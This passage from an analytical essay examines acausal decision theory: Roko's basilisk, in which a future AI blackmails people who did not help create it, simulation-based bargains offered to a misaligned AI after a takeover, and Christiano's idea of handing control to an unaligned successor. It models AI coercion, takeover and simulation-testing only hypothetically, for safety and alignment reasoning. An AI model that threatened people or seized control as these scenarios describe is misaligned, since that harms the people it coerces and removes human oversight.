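An EDT AI would normally leave people who didn't help alone too, because it already knows who helped. It might have a reason to punish them if it was still unsure what people had done, or if it cared about worlds where similar AIs didn't yet exist and took its own choice as evidence of what those AIs would choose.

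An updateless AI could carry out the punishment. LessWrong's reference page on the basilisk describes an earlier agent, Alice, who knows the exact program of a later agent, Bob. Bob does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. Alice works out what Bob will do by running through his reasoning, so her prediction matches whatever he concludes. A UDT or FDT Bob takes this into account and may find that a policy of punishing her benefits him, even though each act of punishment is a waste. Roko's argument used timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.

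### When a threat pays

But such an AI punishes only if the policy of doing so is worth its cost. Let *d* be what the AI gains if its target yields, and *k* what it spends on punishing her if she doesn't. Suppose for now that she would never help unless the threat was real. The AI does better by threatening her if

P(yield) × d > (1 − P(yield)) × k,

which means that P(yield) must exceed k/(d + k). If *d* is 10 and *k* is 2, the chance of her yielding must be greater than 2/12, or one sixth. At a 50% chance, the threat is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the AI. At 10%, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the AI does better not to make it.

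Someone who is known to refuse such threats therefore removes the motive for making them. She doesn't have to be certain to refuse, because on these numbers the threat isn't worth making if the chance that she gives in is less than one-sixth. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky recommended that people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail.

The AI could also offer her a reward. If giving the reward reduces the AI's payoff by 2 and she has a 10% chance of accepting, the offer has an expected value of 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8, while the threat has an expected value of −0.8. The AI rewards only people who help and punishes only people who don't, so an AI that expects few people to respond has reason to prefer rewards.

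The weak point is the amount of resources the punishment would take, since punishing one person might be trivial for a superintelligence. If *k* were 0.001, a one in 10,000 chance of yielding would be about enough to make the threat worthwhile. Punishment could also have hidden downsides, such as retaliation by another superintelligence that sympathized with the victims. The worried user accepts that an AI which expected to lose even a millionth of its resources this way would need a correspondingly large gain from its threats. But nobody can say that the total loss would be large.

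The threat's value also depends on whether the AI can tell who would yield. If it can't, P(yield) is the share of the whole group that would give in, and a few frightened people can make it worthwhile to threaten everyone. With the original numbers, if one person in five would yield, threatening the group is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 per person, and the other four suffer as a result. An AI that predicted each person accurately would have no reason to threaten those four, so someone who will refuse is safer with a good predictor than with a poor one.

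### Two stable outcomes

Refusal may still seem like wishful thinking to someone who imagines that the AI has already settled on its policy. Suppose that helping costs her 5 and that punishment would cost her 100. She will help only if she expects punishment and is willing to give in to threats. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | She gives in to threats | She refuses threats |
|---|---|---|
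| AI punishes those who don't help | 10, −5 | −2, −100 |
| AI never punishes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. In the first, the AI threatens and she yields. She would lose 100 instead of 5 if she refused, and the AI would lose its 10 if it dropped the threat. In the second, the AI never punishes and she refuses. The AI would lose 2 if it started to punish, and she would gain nothing by becoming willing to yield.

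The outcome depends on who adjusts to whom. If the person's policy is fixed and the AI predicts it, she should refuse, because she then gets 0 instead of −5. If the AI's policy is fixed and she predicts it, the AI should threaten, because it then gets 10 instead of 0. Each does better if the other adjusts, and AIs that threaten one another would face the same problem. LessWrong's reference page acknowledges that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, although nobody has shown that UDT or its relatives give in to blackmail either.

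The AI's motive for threatening someone depends on what she eventually does, even if the argument frightens her first. Some readers worry that it may be too late for refusal to protect her, because she should have committed to refusing before she thought about the argument. But if the AI can predict her at all, it can predict that she will be afraid for a while and then refuse. Threatening her therefore gains it no more than threatening someone who was never afraid.

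Refusing still doesn't protect her from an AI that punishes regardless. But she can't observe the AI's policy, so she would have to give up the 5 whether or not the threat was real. On these numbers, doing so makes sense only if it reduces her chance of punishment by more than five percentage points.

### Opposite demands

Even someone willing to obey would have to know what the AI wanted. Many different AIs could come to exist, and one that hated another might punish people for helping its rival. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* credits this objection to the LessWrong user Interstice, who thinks so many possible AIs would be competing for influence that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any of them.

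The worried user replies that AIs that can compete acausally should also be able to cooperate acausally, and could agree not to undermine each other's threats. The user has also argued that the demands don't cancel out, because it is easier to imagine an AI that wants people to help it exist than one that punishes them for helping.

The objection can defeat a moderate threat even if the demands don't cancel out exactly. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI that will punish her for not helping and a 6% chance of one that will punish her for helping. If either punishment would be a loss of 100, helping spares her an expected loss of 10 and exposes her to one of 6. The net benefit of 4 is less than the 5 she gives up by helping. If the 6% were 4%, the net benefit would be 6 and she should help. But if the punishment is bad enough, even a slightly higher chance of the first AI than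 of the second makes helping the better choice.

Possible AIs probably wouldn't all demand that people speed up AI development, because hurried development probably leads to different AIs from those that slow, careful development would produce. An AI that only careful development would produce would lose its chance to exist if people hurried. If a person's help makes little difference to which AI people build or when, no AI gains much by threatening her, and if it makes a large difference, some possible AIs lose by it. An agreement among the AIs wouldn't help her much unless she could work out its terms.

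### Predicting the AI in enough detail

Yudkowsky put more weight on a different obstacle. An AI trying to influence people would do best to have them believe its threat and then not carry it out, so it has a reason to punish only if they can tell a real threat from a bluff. In 2014, he wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for such blackmail even if they tried.

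The inequality can take account of bluffing. Let P₁ be the probability that she helps if the AI will really punish, and P₀ the probability that she helps if it won't. Punishing pays only if

(P₁ − P₀) × d > (1 − P₁) × k.

The difference on the left measures how much her choice depends on the AI's. If P₁ is 0.4, *d* is 10 and *k* is 2, it must exceed 0.12 for punishing to benefit the AI. Suppose instead that an argument she read online has frightened her, and she has a 40% chance of helping regardless of what the AI will do. The AI then gains 4 on average if it never punishes and 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 if it does, so her fear alone gives it no reason to follow through.

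The worried user answers that she only has to understand the part of a superintelligence's reasoning that bears on punishment, and that the argument for punishing is simple enough for a human to grasp. She concedes that if an AI following a theory like FDT could rightly dismiss this argument, then a human who found it convincing must have made a mistake. She can't rule out that a superintelligence would think of considerations she hasn't, so she can't tell whether the simple argument determines what the AI would do. The same ignorance that made it unwise to count on a misaligned AI's gratitude protects her from this threat.

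It may not protect her completely. If the AI lost only 0.001 by punishing, a dependence of 0.00006 would be enough, and it is hard to be sure that human guesses about AI are that uninformative. The user suggests that an AI could reduce this loss further by carrying out its threats only in a small, random selection of worlds. That would reduce her expected punishment by the same proportion.

### Building a different AI

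Builders also have some choice over what they build. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky said that if he expected a design to torture people who hadn't helped, he would "just build a different AI instead". A threat can therefore make an AI less likely to exist. If developers learn that one design would punish people and another wouldn't, they have good reason to choose the second, and P₁ falls below P₀. Punishing would then be a bad policy for the AI even if it used no resources.

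This works well against the benevolent AI that Roko described, because its builders would choose its goals deliberately. It is less effective against a misaligned AI, whose builders might not discover whether it would punish people before they deploy it. A cautious builder also can't stop a competitor from building the AI that she rejected.

### Is there a decisive reply?

The worried user's main complaint is that LessWrong's users agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans but don't agree on why. The user finds none of their replies conclusive, and so considers the question still open. Each of the replies above does have a gap. Yudkowsky has said that there are further obstacles, but he won't discuss them in case someone finds a way around them. His claim offers little comfort, since nobody can check the argument behind it.

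One commenter under *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggested writing an explicit program for an agent that reasons its way into giving in to acausal blackmail, then checking whether each step is rational. Whoever wrote the program would at least have to specify how the agent knows that the blackmailer exists and why it gives that possibility so much weight. The commenter also thought that worrying about the basilisk was a poor use of time for anyone but a professional decision theorist when AI posed more concrete dangers.

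Several replies can together make the threat very unlikely to work, even if none is conclusive. Suppose someone thinks that refusal, opposite demands, the difficulty of prediction and the freedom to build something else each have an 80% chance of defeating it. If the four were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. They aren't independent, so the real figure should be higher, but the threat also depends on an updateless AI with the right goals existing, which lowers the probability.

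The user argues that even someone who gives the basilisk a probability of 0.1% should not ignore it, because sufficiently bad torture matters more than anything else. The commenter replies that an outcome has to be likely enough as well as bad enough to matter. They now disagree more about whether a tiny chance of an enormous harm should decide what someone does, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, than about the basilisk itself.

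### Choosing whether to work on AI

The user concludes that a person who feels trapped should speed up AI, or at least consider quitting a job in alignment research. This advice is bad even for someone who takes the threat seriously. The more readily people act on such fears, the higher P(yield) becomes, and a high P(yield) makes threats worthwhile. She would also have to guess what the AI wanted, and might help the wrong one. She would be putting everyone at risk to protect herself, since the technology she was speeding up may be misaligned.

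Someone deciding whether to work on AI can therefore ignore the basilisk and consider the likely effects of her work. Those who already build AI can take a modest precaution from Roko's original post and avoid designing a system that would punish people for what they failed to do before it existed.

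## Paying a hostile AI through simulations

A misaligned AI that has taken over needs nothing from the humans in its own world, but humans elsewhere might have something to offer it. If alignment succeeded in another branch or on another planet, the people there could own whole galaxies, and some of them might gladly give up a few planets to save others from a misaligned AI. Since they can't send planets to an AI in another world, they could create an AI that doesn't know which kind of world it is in and give the planets to that one.

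### From Nelson to anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about future technology. He imagined a rogue AI, released by accident in 2040, whose only goal was to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It was about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. Nelson would promise publicly, in 2007, what he would do if people built a friendly AI instead. Around 2050 he would ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have been, with the same beliefs and observations, and to run it until it had to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy chose to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read his promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

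*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post about this plan, notes that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar threat against a human three years earlier. Dr. Evil is about to attack the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, who also believes he is Dr. Evil. They will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

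Another post on the same blog lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. Its builders might have programmed it to share their certainty that they weren't in one. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it. The blogger thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but still worth trying.

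An AI might also rewrite itself to ignore such promises before it looked at the outside world. A faithful copy would do the same, so the promise would deter neither of them. But the rewrite is risky because the AI might be in a simulation. Suppose it has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it destroys humanity and a 95% chance if it doesn't. If it ignores the promise, it finishes only if it is real, so its overall chance is 0.99 times the probability that it is real. This beats 0.95 only if it is more than 96% confident that it is real.

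Nelson's reward suits an AI that wants a calculation done, because the answer is the same wherever the calculation runs, but an AI that wants paperclips has no use for simulated ones. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the general idea that an AI which suspects it is in a simulation may act to please whoever is running it. He called this anthropic capture. *Message to Any Future AI*, which includes Nelson's plan, addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats humans.

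### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version, which offers the AI real planets, a reward useful even to an AI that only cares about making paperclips. Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through a large part of the universe. Humanity then uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate civilizations that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail that an AI only just capable of taking over the world can't tell whether it is in a simulation. (If no computer simulation were convincing enough, humanity could set aside real planets, let life evolve there, and watch.) In some of these worlds a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators observe what it does next.

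To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also alter its code so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has altered its code, the most it can receive is a server to run on.

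An AI that takes over in base reality, a world that is not itself a simulation, has the same evidence and faces the same choice. Sparing the Earth there costs it one planet. If *p* is its credence that it is in a simulation that pays, and it is otherwise in base reality, a paperclipper complies when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which means that *p* must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. The AI may also suspect that it is in some other simulation, whose makers don't care how it treats humans. Nothing it does there wins or loses a real planet, so that possibility drops out, and the paying simulation has only to be more than a tenth as likely as base reality.

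The AI has to commit itself early because its uncertainty won't last. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 when it takes over. By sparing humans, it gains an expected 5 planets and gives up an expected half a planet. Centuries later it has settled thousands of stars, and it doubts that anyone would bother to simulate so much, so *p* has fallen to 0.01. Sparing humans now gains it an expected tenth of a planet and gives up almost a whole one. An AI in base reality would then kill them if it were still free to. The simulators therefore reward only AIs that bind themselves while they are still unsure, and they treat any attempt to find out first whether the world is simulated as a refusal.

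Even a CDT AI would accept these terms, because if it is in a simulation, its commitment causes the payment. Keeping the commitment is harder. An AI that rewrites itself must ensure that every later version honours the promise, so it has to solve its own alignment problem. Matolcsi thinks this adds little extra work, since a sensible AI would have to solve that problem anyway before building smarter successors.

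Soares had objected to bargains with AIs on the grounds that humans can't specify what they really want. Matolcsi answers that he isn't asking for much. He argues that the AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it learned during training to predict what people would approve of, and that being left alone on Earth is fairly easy to describe. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving people in peace, fewer in proportion to the number of people it killed in the takeover, and two if it preserved only some of the population in freedom. It could earn up to ten more by improving the Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't object to.

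Some people in the simulated worlds would suffer at the hands of AIs that refused. Matolcsi would prefer to fill these worlds with unconscious imitations of people, or with volunteers from outside playing parts. Failing that, he would give the inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. The simulators couldn't always use unconscious imitations of the AI, because then a sentient AI in base reality could work out that it was real.

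### What a planet costs

How high *p* is depends on how many simulations there are. Let *s* be the share of worlds in which alignment succeeds, counted by weight, and suppose that misaligned AIs take over in all the others. Each successful civilization runs *n* simulations in which an AI takes over, and pays *g* planets to each AI that spares its humans. If sparing them costs an AI *c* planets in base reality, it complies when

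s × n × g > (1 − s) × c.

If half of all worlds succeed, for example, and each of those runs two simulations, an AI that knows nothing else about its situation should think it 2/3 likely that it is simulated. The number of simulations and the reward for each appear in the inequality only as a product, which is the total that each successful civilization pays. With *c* at one planet, the totals are:

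| Share of worlds that succeed | Total payment must exceed | Simulations needed at 10 planets each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 planet | 1 |
| 1/10 | 9 planets | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 planets | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | about 100 million |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² planets | about 4 × 10²¹ |

Even a billion planets would be a small part of what a civilization with billions of galaxies owned. The last row is impossible or nearly impossible to achieve.

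The same inequality applies to an acausal trade without simulations. The successful humans devote some of their planets to paperclips, and in exchange the paperclipper leaves humans one planet in the world it controls. A UDT paperclipper that cared about paperclips in every world wouldn't mind whether the humans ran a hundred simulations at ten planets each or predicted it accurately and devoted a thousand planets to paperclips. Several people commenting on Matolcsi's proposal concluded that the simulations were an unnecessary complication. Matolcsi largely agreed about such an AI, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. An AI that followed CDT would ignore the acausal offer but might still worry that it was in a simulation.

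The humans gain from the trade because they value a planet with eight billion people on it far more than ten empty ones, while a paperclipper values all planets about equally.

This advantage disappears if they ask for half the universe. The AI then loses half a universe, and no successful civilization can offer more than the one universe it has. If half of all worlds succeed, each must give up more than half of its universe to receive half of somebody else's. If fewer than a third succeed, even giving up everything would not be enough. Humans in a failed world can't compensate the AI out of what it hands over to them either, since they would have to return more than they received.

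Matolcsi hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task. The simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared humans, and at most a 25% chance if it did neither. In the comments, he accepted that this was less likely to work. Anyone, including other AIs, could simulate such an AI and make it a similar offer, so humans couldn't expect to be the only ones it tried to please.

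The AI may also give up more than one planet. If the fastest way to launch its probes is to turn the whole Earth into a factory, sparing the inhabitants delays the launch. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of everything reachable. If alien civilizations are expanding as well, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. Ten planets would be far too little to make up for that, but one part in ten million of a successful civilization's resources would exceed the loss by the same ten-to-one margin. Whether that is enough depends on the odds of success. If only one world in a billion succeeds, each successful civilization would have to give up about ten universes to compensate the AIs in all the other worlds for a loss of one part in a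 hundred million.

### Do the survivors weigh enough?

Soares had already discussed this trade in the comments on his essay, which argues that cooperative agents needn't be kind to humans. He conceded that the trade might gain something, but doubted that the surviving branches would have enough weight. If a developer gives alignment a 20% chance, it doesn't follow that alignment succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from her present situation. She may not know whether the problem is so easy that nearly all of them succeed or so hard that nearly all fail. If it is that hard, almost all her counterparts in branches that split off recently die too. Suppose that success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with a 50% chance. The surviving branches would have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, and Soares estimates that they would struggle to secure a single star for the others even if they traded away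 all their matter.

Matolcsi asks why only recent branches should count. A branch that separated 200 years ago contains a human civilization that might have handled AI much better, and its members could run the same simulations. Soares replies that earlier branches contain more survivors, but those survivors have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours than about people who were almost them.

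The two also argued about whether Soares could believe in such long odds and still think his work worthwhile. Quantum events decades ago determined which children were born, so a single coincidence can determine whether a particular safety researcher exists. If that researcher lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, the coincidence has changed the odds by about 2⁻³³, trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over shorter periods, a researcher losing a week to illness would change the odds by less, but still by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

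Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start fifty years ago, since different people would then have been born. He was much less sure about the last few years, and thought it reasonable to work for the sake of the worlds where work still makes a difference. That is a good reason to keep working, but it doesn't justify 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate for someone who thinks a lifetime's effort has a real chance of mattering. Soares said he had meant the figure as the point at which a star becomes too much to offer, not as an estimate. But the argument shows only that the weight is well above 2⁻⁷⁵. A weight of one in ten billion would be consistent with it, and would be too small to compensate an AI for a year's delay.

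The AI's own estimate of *s* also matters, and Matolcsi suggests ways to raise it or make it less relevant. The simulators could include some worlds where humans are even more disorganized than we are, so that an AI that finds its makers hopeless will think more competent humans may be watching. They could simulate smaller universes, so that the AI expects the simulators to be richer than anyone it can see. They could also interfere with its reasoning about how likely humans were to succeed, although he isn't sure this would be ethical.

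### Paying an AI whose goals nobody knows

Successful humans also have to decide which AIs to pay. In one failed world the AI makes paperclips, in another it builds giant gold obelisks, and the successful humans don't know what killed their counterparts in either. Soares thought that dividing their resources among all the possible AIs would leave too little for each.

Matolcsi argues that the trade still works when there are many possible kinds of misaligned AI. Suppose there are a million equally likely kinds, and that civilizations succeed in half of all worlds. Each successful civilization picks one kind at random and gives it ten planets. The obelisk-builder takes over in one millionth of the failed worlds, where it gives up one planet to spare humans, and receives ten planets in one millionth of the successful ones. On average it gets ten planets for every one it gives up, and so does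 every other kind.

Soares then argued that the survivors couldn't pick so accurately. They would be choosing among all the AIs that seemed plausible to them, most of which might never exist in any branch of real weight. He compared this to looking at a gas that has spread through a room and trying to work out how it was once arranged. Countless arrangements look right, but very few would return to the corner where the gas started if traced backward in time. Matolcsi answered that the young AI can't tell either whether it is one of the AIs that physics really produces or only one that looked plausible to a simulator. Finding itself with a particular goal in a particular world therefore isn't evidence that it is real.

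Soares accepted that some copies of any agent are in simulations, but he thought they probably carried little weight compared with copies in ordinary physical worlds, and he saw no particular reason to expect their simulators to reward an AI for kindness. Matolcsi considers humanity's successful descendants among the most obvious candidates to want to simulate this period. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and learn that some humans meant to carry it out.

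Soares added that an AI that cares about the universe outside won't be swayed by the number of its simulated copies. One that cares about its copies' experiences, he said, will regard the scheme as a threat and ignore it. The first point is right, but the total payment could still persuade such an AI. The second depends on what happens to an AI that refuses. Matolcsi would let it live on a server, and he wants every AI the simulators create to be glad that it exists. His proposal is therefore an offer by the baseline test, because an AI that declines is no worse off than if nobody had simulated it. Nelson's plan to switch off an AI that refuses looks more like a threat, at least to an AI that wants to survive.

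### Would anyone pay?

Soares suspects that the survivors would have better uses for their planets. He thinks one big universe offers more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so giving up part of theirs for a rescue would be a loss. Matolcsi agrees that trading ten planets for one inhabited planet is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare. But he thinks plenty of people would find it obviously worthwhile to make that trade to save everyone on Earth, and a small minority could provide all the planets needed. He also thinks it is inconsistent to warn people that AI will kill their children while declining to give up a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it.

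People who survived might lose interest in paying. A million years after alignment succeeds, nobody would still be afraid, but keeping the promise would still mean giving up ten planets. One commenter pointed out that people can't bind their future selves, and compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost one part in a hundred million of his wealth. Another commenter argued that a young AI, unable to know whether the survivors would keep their word, would put the chance at 50% and still take the deal. In that case, an AI offered ten planets would need to be more than 1/6 confident that it was in a human simulation, instead of 1/11.

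Other commenters warned him not to make firm commitments about acausal trade before anyone understood how to deal with acausal blackmail. He settled for a weaker promise that if he lives to see alignment succeed, and nobody has found a serious reason against the scheme, he will argue for it and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it.

The AI can run simulations too. After winning, it could create many young AIs and reward those that pursued their goals without regard for humans, and it might have far more worlds in which to do this. Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources compared with the rewards offered in them. A paperclipper that values every planet equally won't give up ten to gain one, whereas some humans will, so he expects it to be hard for anyone to outbid humans for the Earth in particular. This seems right for a paperclipper, but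 it would be less reassuring if other rivals cared about the Earth in some peculiar way.

### A pool of civilizations

If humanity loses most of its own branches, other species might still pay. Suppose three civilizations each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI, and each intends, if it keeps control, to pay the AIs that took over the others. Provided the AIs accept, each civilization dies only if all three lose control, so its risk falls from 1/2 to 1/8. A commenter argued that civilizations would all want to join such a pool if they didn't yet know how capable they were.

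Soares did the calculation on a larger scale. He assumed that each member would spend a millionth of its resources on rescuing others, that one civilization in a thousand would survive to pay, and that an AI would charge a thousand times what it gives up, to cover distance, transaction costs and competing offers. The failed civilizations could then expect a trillionth of the universe (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²), far more than the Earth.

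He didn't endorse these figures. If alignment is too hard for any civilization that resembles ours, most members of the pool will fail together. Civilizations that can see they are more capable may not want to support the rest, as healthy people may not want to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour. They would have agreed to help before they knew how capable they were, but whether they should still do so depends on how much of its knowledge an agent ought to set aside. Other agents may also be competing for the same AI's cooperation. And aliens who did make such a trade might give humans something they never asked for, such as freedom and a budget of wishes, which many humans might not survive.

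Matolcsi offered to bet Soares on what a panel of judges would decide about their dispute. While they were drafting the terms in private, Soares conceded that his argument about picking the right AIs was wrong. He now agreed that simulators needn't guess which AIs physics produces. They could find a planet where life had evolved, wait until its inhabitants were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI. He also accepted that a more than negligible share of rescuers might act because of the bargain, rather than on a whim.

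Soares didn't accept that humans should therefore expect to be spared. He argued that advanced aliens who wait for a real AI don't need to hide from it, and could openly offer it a star for its former masters or stored copies of their minds. Some might do this out of kindness or because of an agreement, and others for reasons that humans wouldn't like. Soares still thinks oblivion is the most likely result of a takeover, and something strange the second most likely. Matolcsi still considers the proposal a strong argument against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. But he now thinks it is essentially an insurance contract between young civilizations, most of which don't yet know how they will fare.

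### Deploying with a rescue in prospect

In the earlier example, the developer gets 100 from deploying an aligned AI, 75 from waiting, and 0 from deploying a misaligned AI. Suppose she now values life on a spared Earth at 30 and thinks a misaligned AI has a one in three chance of sparing it. Deploying a misaligned AI then has an expected value of 10, and deploying at a probability *a* of alignment is worth 100*a* + 10(1 − *a*). This exceeds 75 when *a* is more than 65/90, or about 0.72, compared with 0.75 without the proposal.

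The shift changes her decision only if her confidence is between 0.72 and 0.75, and it may not change it even then. Suppose the 75 from waiting is an expected value, because someone will eventually build a superintelligence and it has a 75% chance of being aligned. Then a milder failure also raises the value of waiting, to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5, and the threshold returns to exactly 0.75.

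For someone who values resources linearly, the trade barely changes the value of either success or failure. Receiving one planet out of a reachable universe raises the value of failure from 0 to a tiny fraction of a point, and the ten or more planets that the survivors give up lower the value of success by slightly more. One commenter observed that the trade can extend the benefits of success but provides no reason to prefer a world where alignment fails, because nobody gives up any planets unless alignment succeeds somewhere.

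The proposal could encourage a developer to be reckless if she cares mainly about people now alive and is confident that an AI would spare them. If she valued failure at 60 and waiting still at 75, she would deploy at any probability of alignment above 37.5%. But she should also value waiting more highly, since the same people are alive while she waits. If she valued waiting at 95, her threshold would be 87.5%.

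An AI that spares Earth could still kill many people while taking over. It would lose at most ten planets of reward for killing them, so it has little reason to avoid violence that would help it win a universe. Matolcsi himself endorses another writer's estimate that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, and he wants people to prevent one by ordinary means.

Insurance can also do harm by making developers less careful. If developers in similar positions all deploy sooner because they expect a rescue, more worlds fail and fewer remain to provide it. When the share that succeeds falls from a half to a tenth, each successful world must give up at least 9 planets instead of 1 to have one planet spared in each failed world. That is still trivial for a civilization with galaxies. The additional failed worlds lose far more, since at best they keep the Earth and lose everything else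 they might have reached.

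## Handing control to an unaligned successor that would do the same for us

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether humans who struggled to align an AI might do better to deliberately hand control of the world to a successor with its own values. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

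### A deliberately implausible plan

Christiano's main example of a good successor is an entire civilization. Humans would simulate an Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until it produced a society of intelligent beings. When these beings were slightly less advanced than present-day humans, the humans would show them the real world and hand them control of it. Christiano admits this is a hopelessly impractical way to make an AI and calls the whole idea completely insane. He uses it to find out whether any unaligned mind could be a good successor.

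Handing over control makes sense only if the successors would be safer in charge than humans are. Christiano thinks they would be, because they would live on computers. They might run a thousand times faster than humans, an ecological disaster wouldn't starve them, and any AI they built wouldn't think much faster than they did.

If every civilization followed the plan, each would give up its home and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks everyone would prefer this exchange to a 10% risk of extinction. But a civilization that refused to take part could keep its own world and receive a second one from somebody more generous. He therefore adds a test in which the simulators watch what the simulated civilization does when it faces the same choice, and let it out only if it would hand control to strangers rather than risk extinction. The simulated beings have to think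 they evolved naturally, so the simulators must give them a convincing fossil record and sky.

The test also makes the plan workable when few civilizations take part. If only one in ten does, a participant has to simulate about ten civilizations to find a willing one, so the search takes ten times as much computation. But participants give their worlds only to other participants, so on average each still receives one world for the one it gives up.

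### Directly and indirectly good successors

In the comments, Wei Dai divided good successors into two kinds. A directly good successor uses its part of the universe in ways that are good by human standards. An indirectly good one may do nothing humans value, but handing control to it "causes", in an acausal sense, an aligned AI to gain control somewhere far away. *Project Ideas* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, similarly separates the moral and decision-theoretic cases for Christiano's plan.

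A CDT agent can accept the moral case, since giving the universe to a directly good successor has good effects. But people can easily be wrong about which successors are good. Christiano warns that an AI could be conscious, and so deserve kindness, while wanting things that have no value. People who expect to be proud of their AI descendants tend to think of children, but he finds it just as realistic to think of an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. He also expects that developers can make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, whatever the AIs want.

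A simulated civilization is a more promising candidate because it would arise from a process like the one that produced humans. Christiano doubts that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, would matter much morally. One commenter objected that a successor whose values humans approve of is an aligned AI. The disagreement is mostly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, so simulated beings pursuing their own aims would not count.

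Researchers still disagree about how much an unaligned AI's universe would be worth. In a later online discussion, one participant guessed that perhaps half of its value would come from acausal trade and half from the AI itself being valuable. Another thought the universe's total value could well be negative, partly because such an AI would compete with better civilizations for influence over vulnerable AIs elsewhere.

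### How much dependence a handover needs

To isolate the indirect case, suppose that two civilizations place no value on each other's aims. Each has a 0.9 chance of aligning its own AI if it keeps control, and gets nothing from its own world if it fails. Each scores 1 for every world in which its own values prevail, and doesn't mind which world it is. Suppose also that a civilization which receives a world is sure to use it as it wishes. The expected scores for one of them are:

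| | Other keeps control | Other hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps control | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Hands over | 0 | 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so a CDT civilization that is sure it isn't in a simulation never hands over.

For an acausal theory, write h₁ for the probability that the other hands over if this civilization does, and h₀ for the probability that it hands over if this one keeps control. Handing over scores h₁ and keeping control scores 0.9 + h₀, so handing over wins only if

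h₁ − h₀ > 0.9.

The dependence has to be this high because the exchange raises each side's score only from 0.9 to 1. As alignment gets harder, each side gives up less by handing over, and the threshold falls. The last two columns take h₁ as 0.9 and h₀ as 0.1, a dependence of 0.8:

| Chance of aligning its own AI | Dependence must exceed | Score for keeping control | Score for handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
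| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If a civilization that receives a world might still lose it, the threshold rises. Let *a* be the chance of aligning an AI at home and *b* the chance of keeping a world that somebody else hands over. The dependence must then exceed *a*/*b*, which is about 0.947 when *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.95. If *b* is no higher than *a*, even complete dependence isn't enough, so the plan needs newcomers who face less risk than their hosts.

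General similarity between two civilizations probably wouldn't produce a dependence of 0.9, but Christiano's test might. Suppose aliens simulate humans, and their test passes 98% of the civilizations that would hand over control and 5% of those that wouldn't. The dependence is the difference, 0.93, which is just enough to justify handing over control if humans have a 0.9 chance of aligning their own AI. If humans think there is only a 50% chance that anyone is running such a test on them, the dependence drops to 0.465, and they should hand over control only if their own chance of success is lower than that.

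Christiano thinks that a similar argument should persuade a CDT agent, since it may itself be in a simulation, like the AI in Matolcsi's proposal. Say that being let out is worth 1, that keeping control inside a simulation is worth nothing, and that *p* is the agent's credence that it is inside. With a 0.9 chance of aligning its AI in the real world, it should hand over if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.9,

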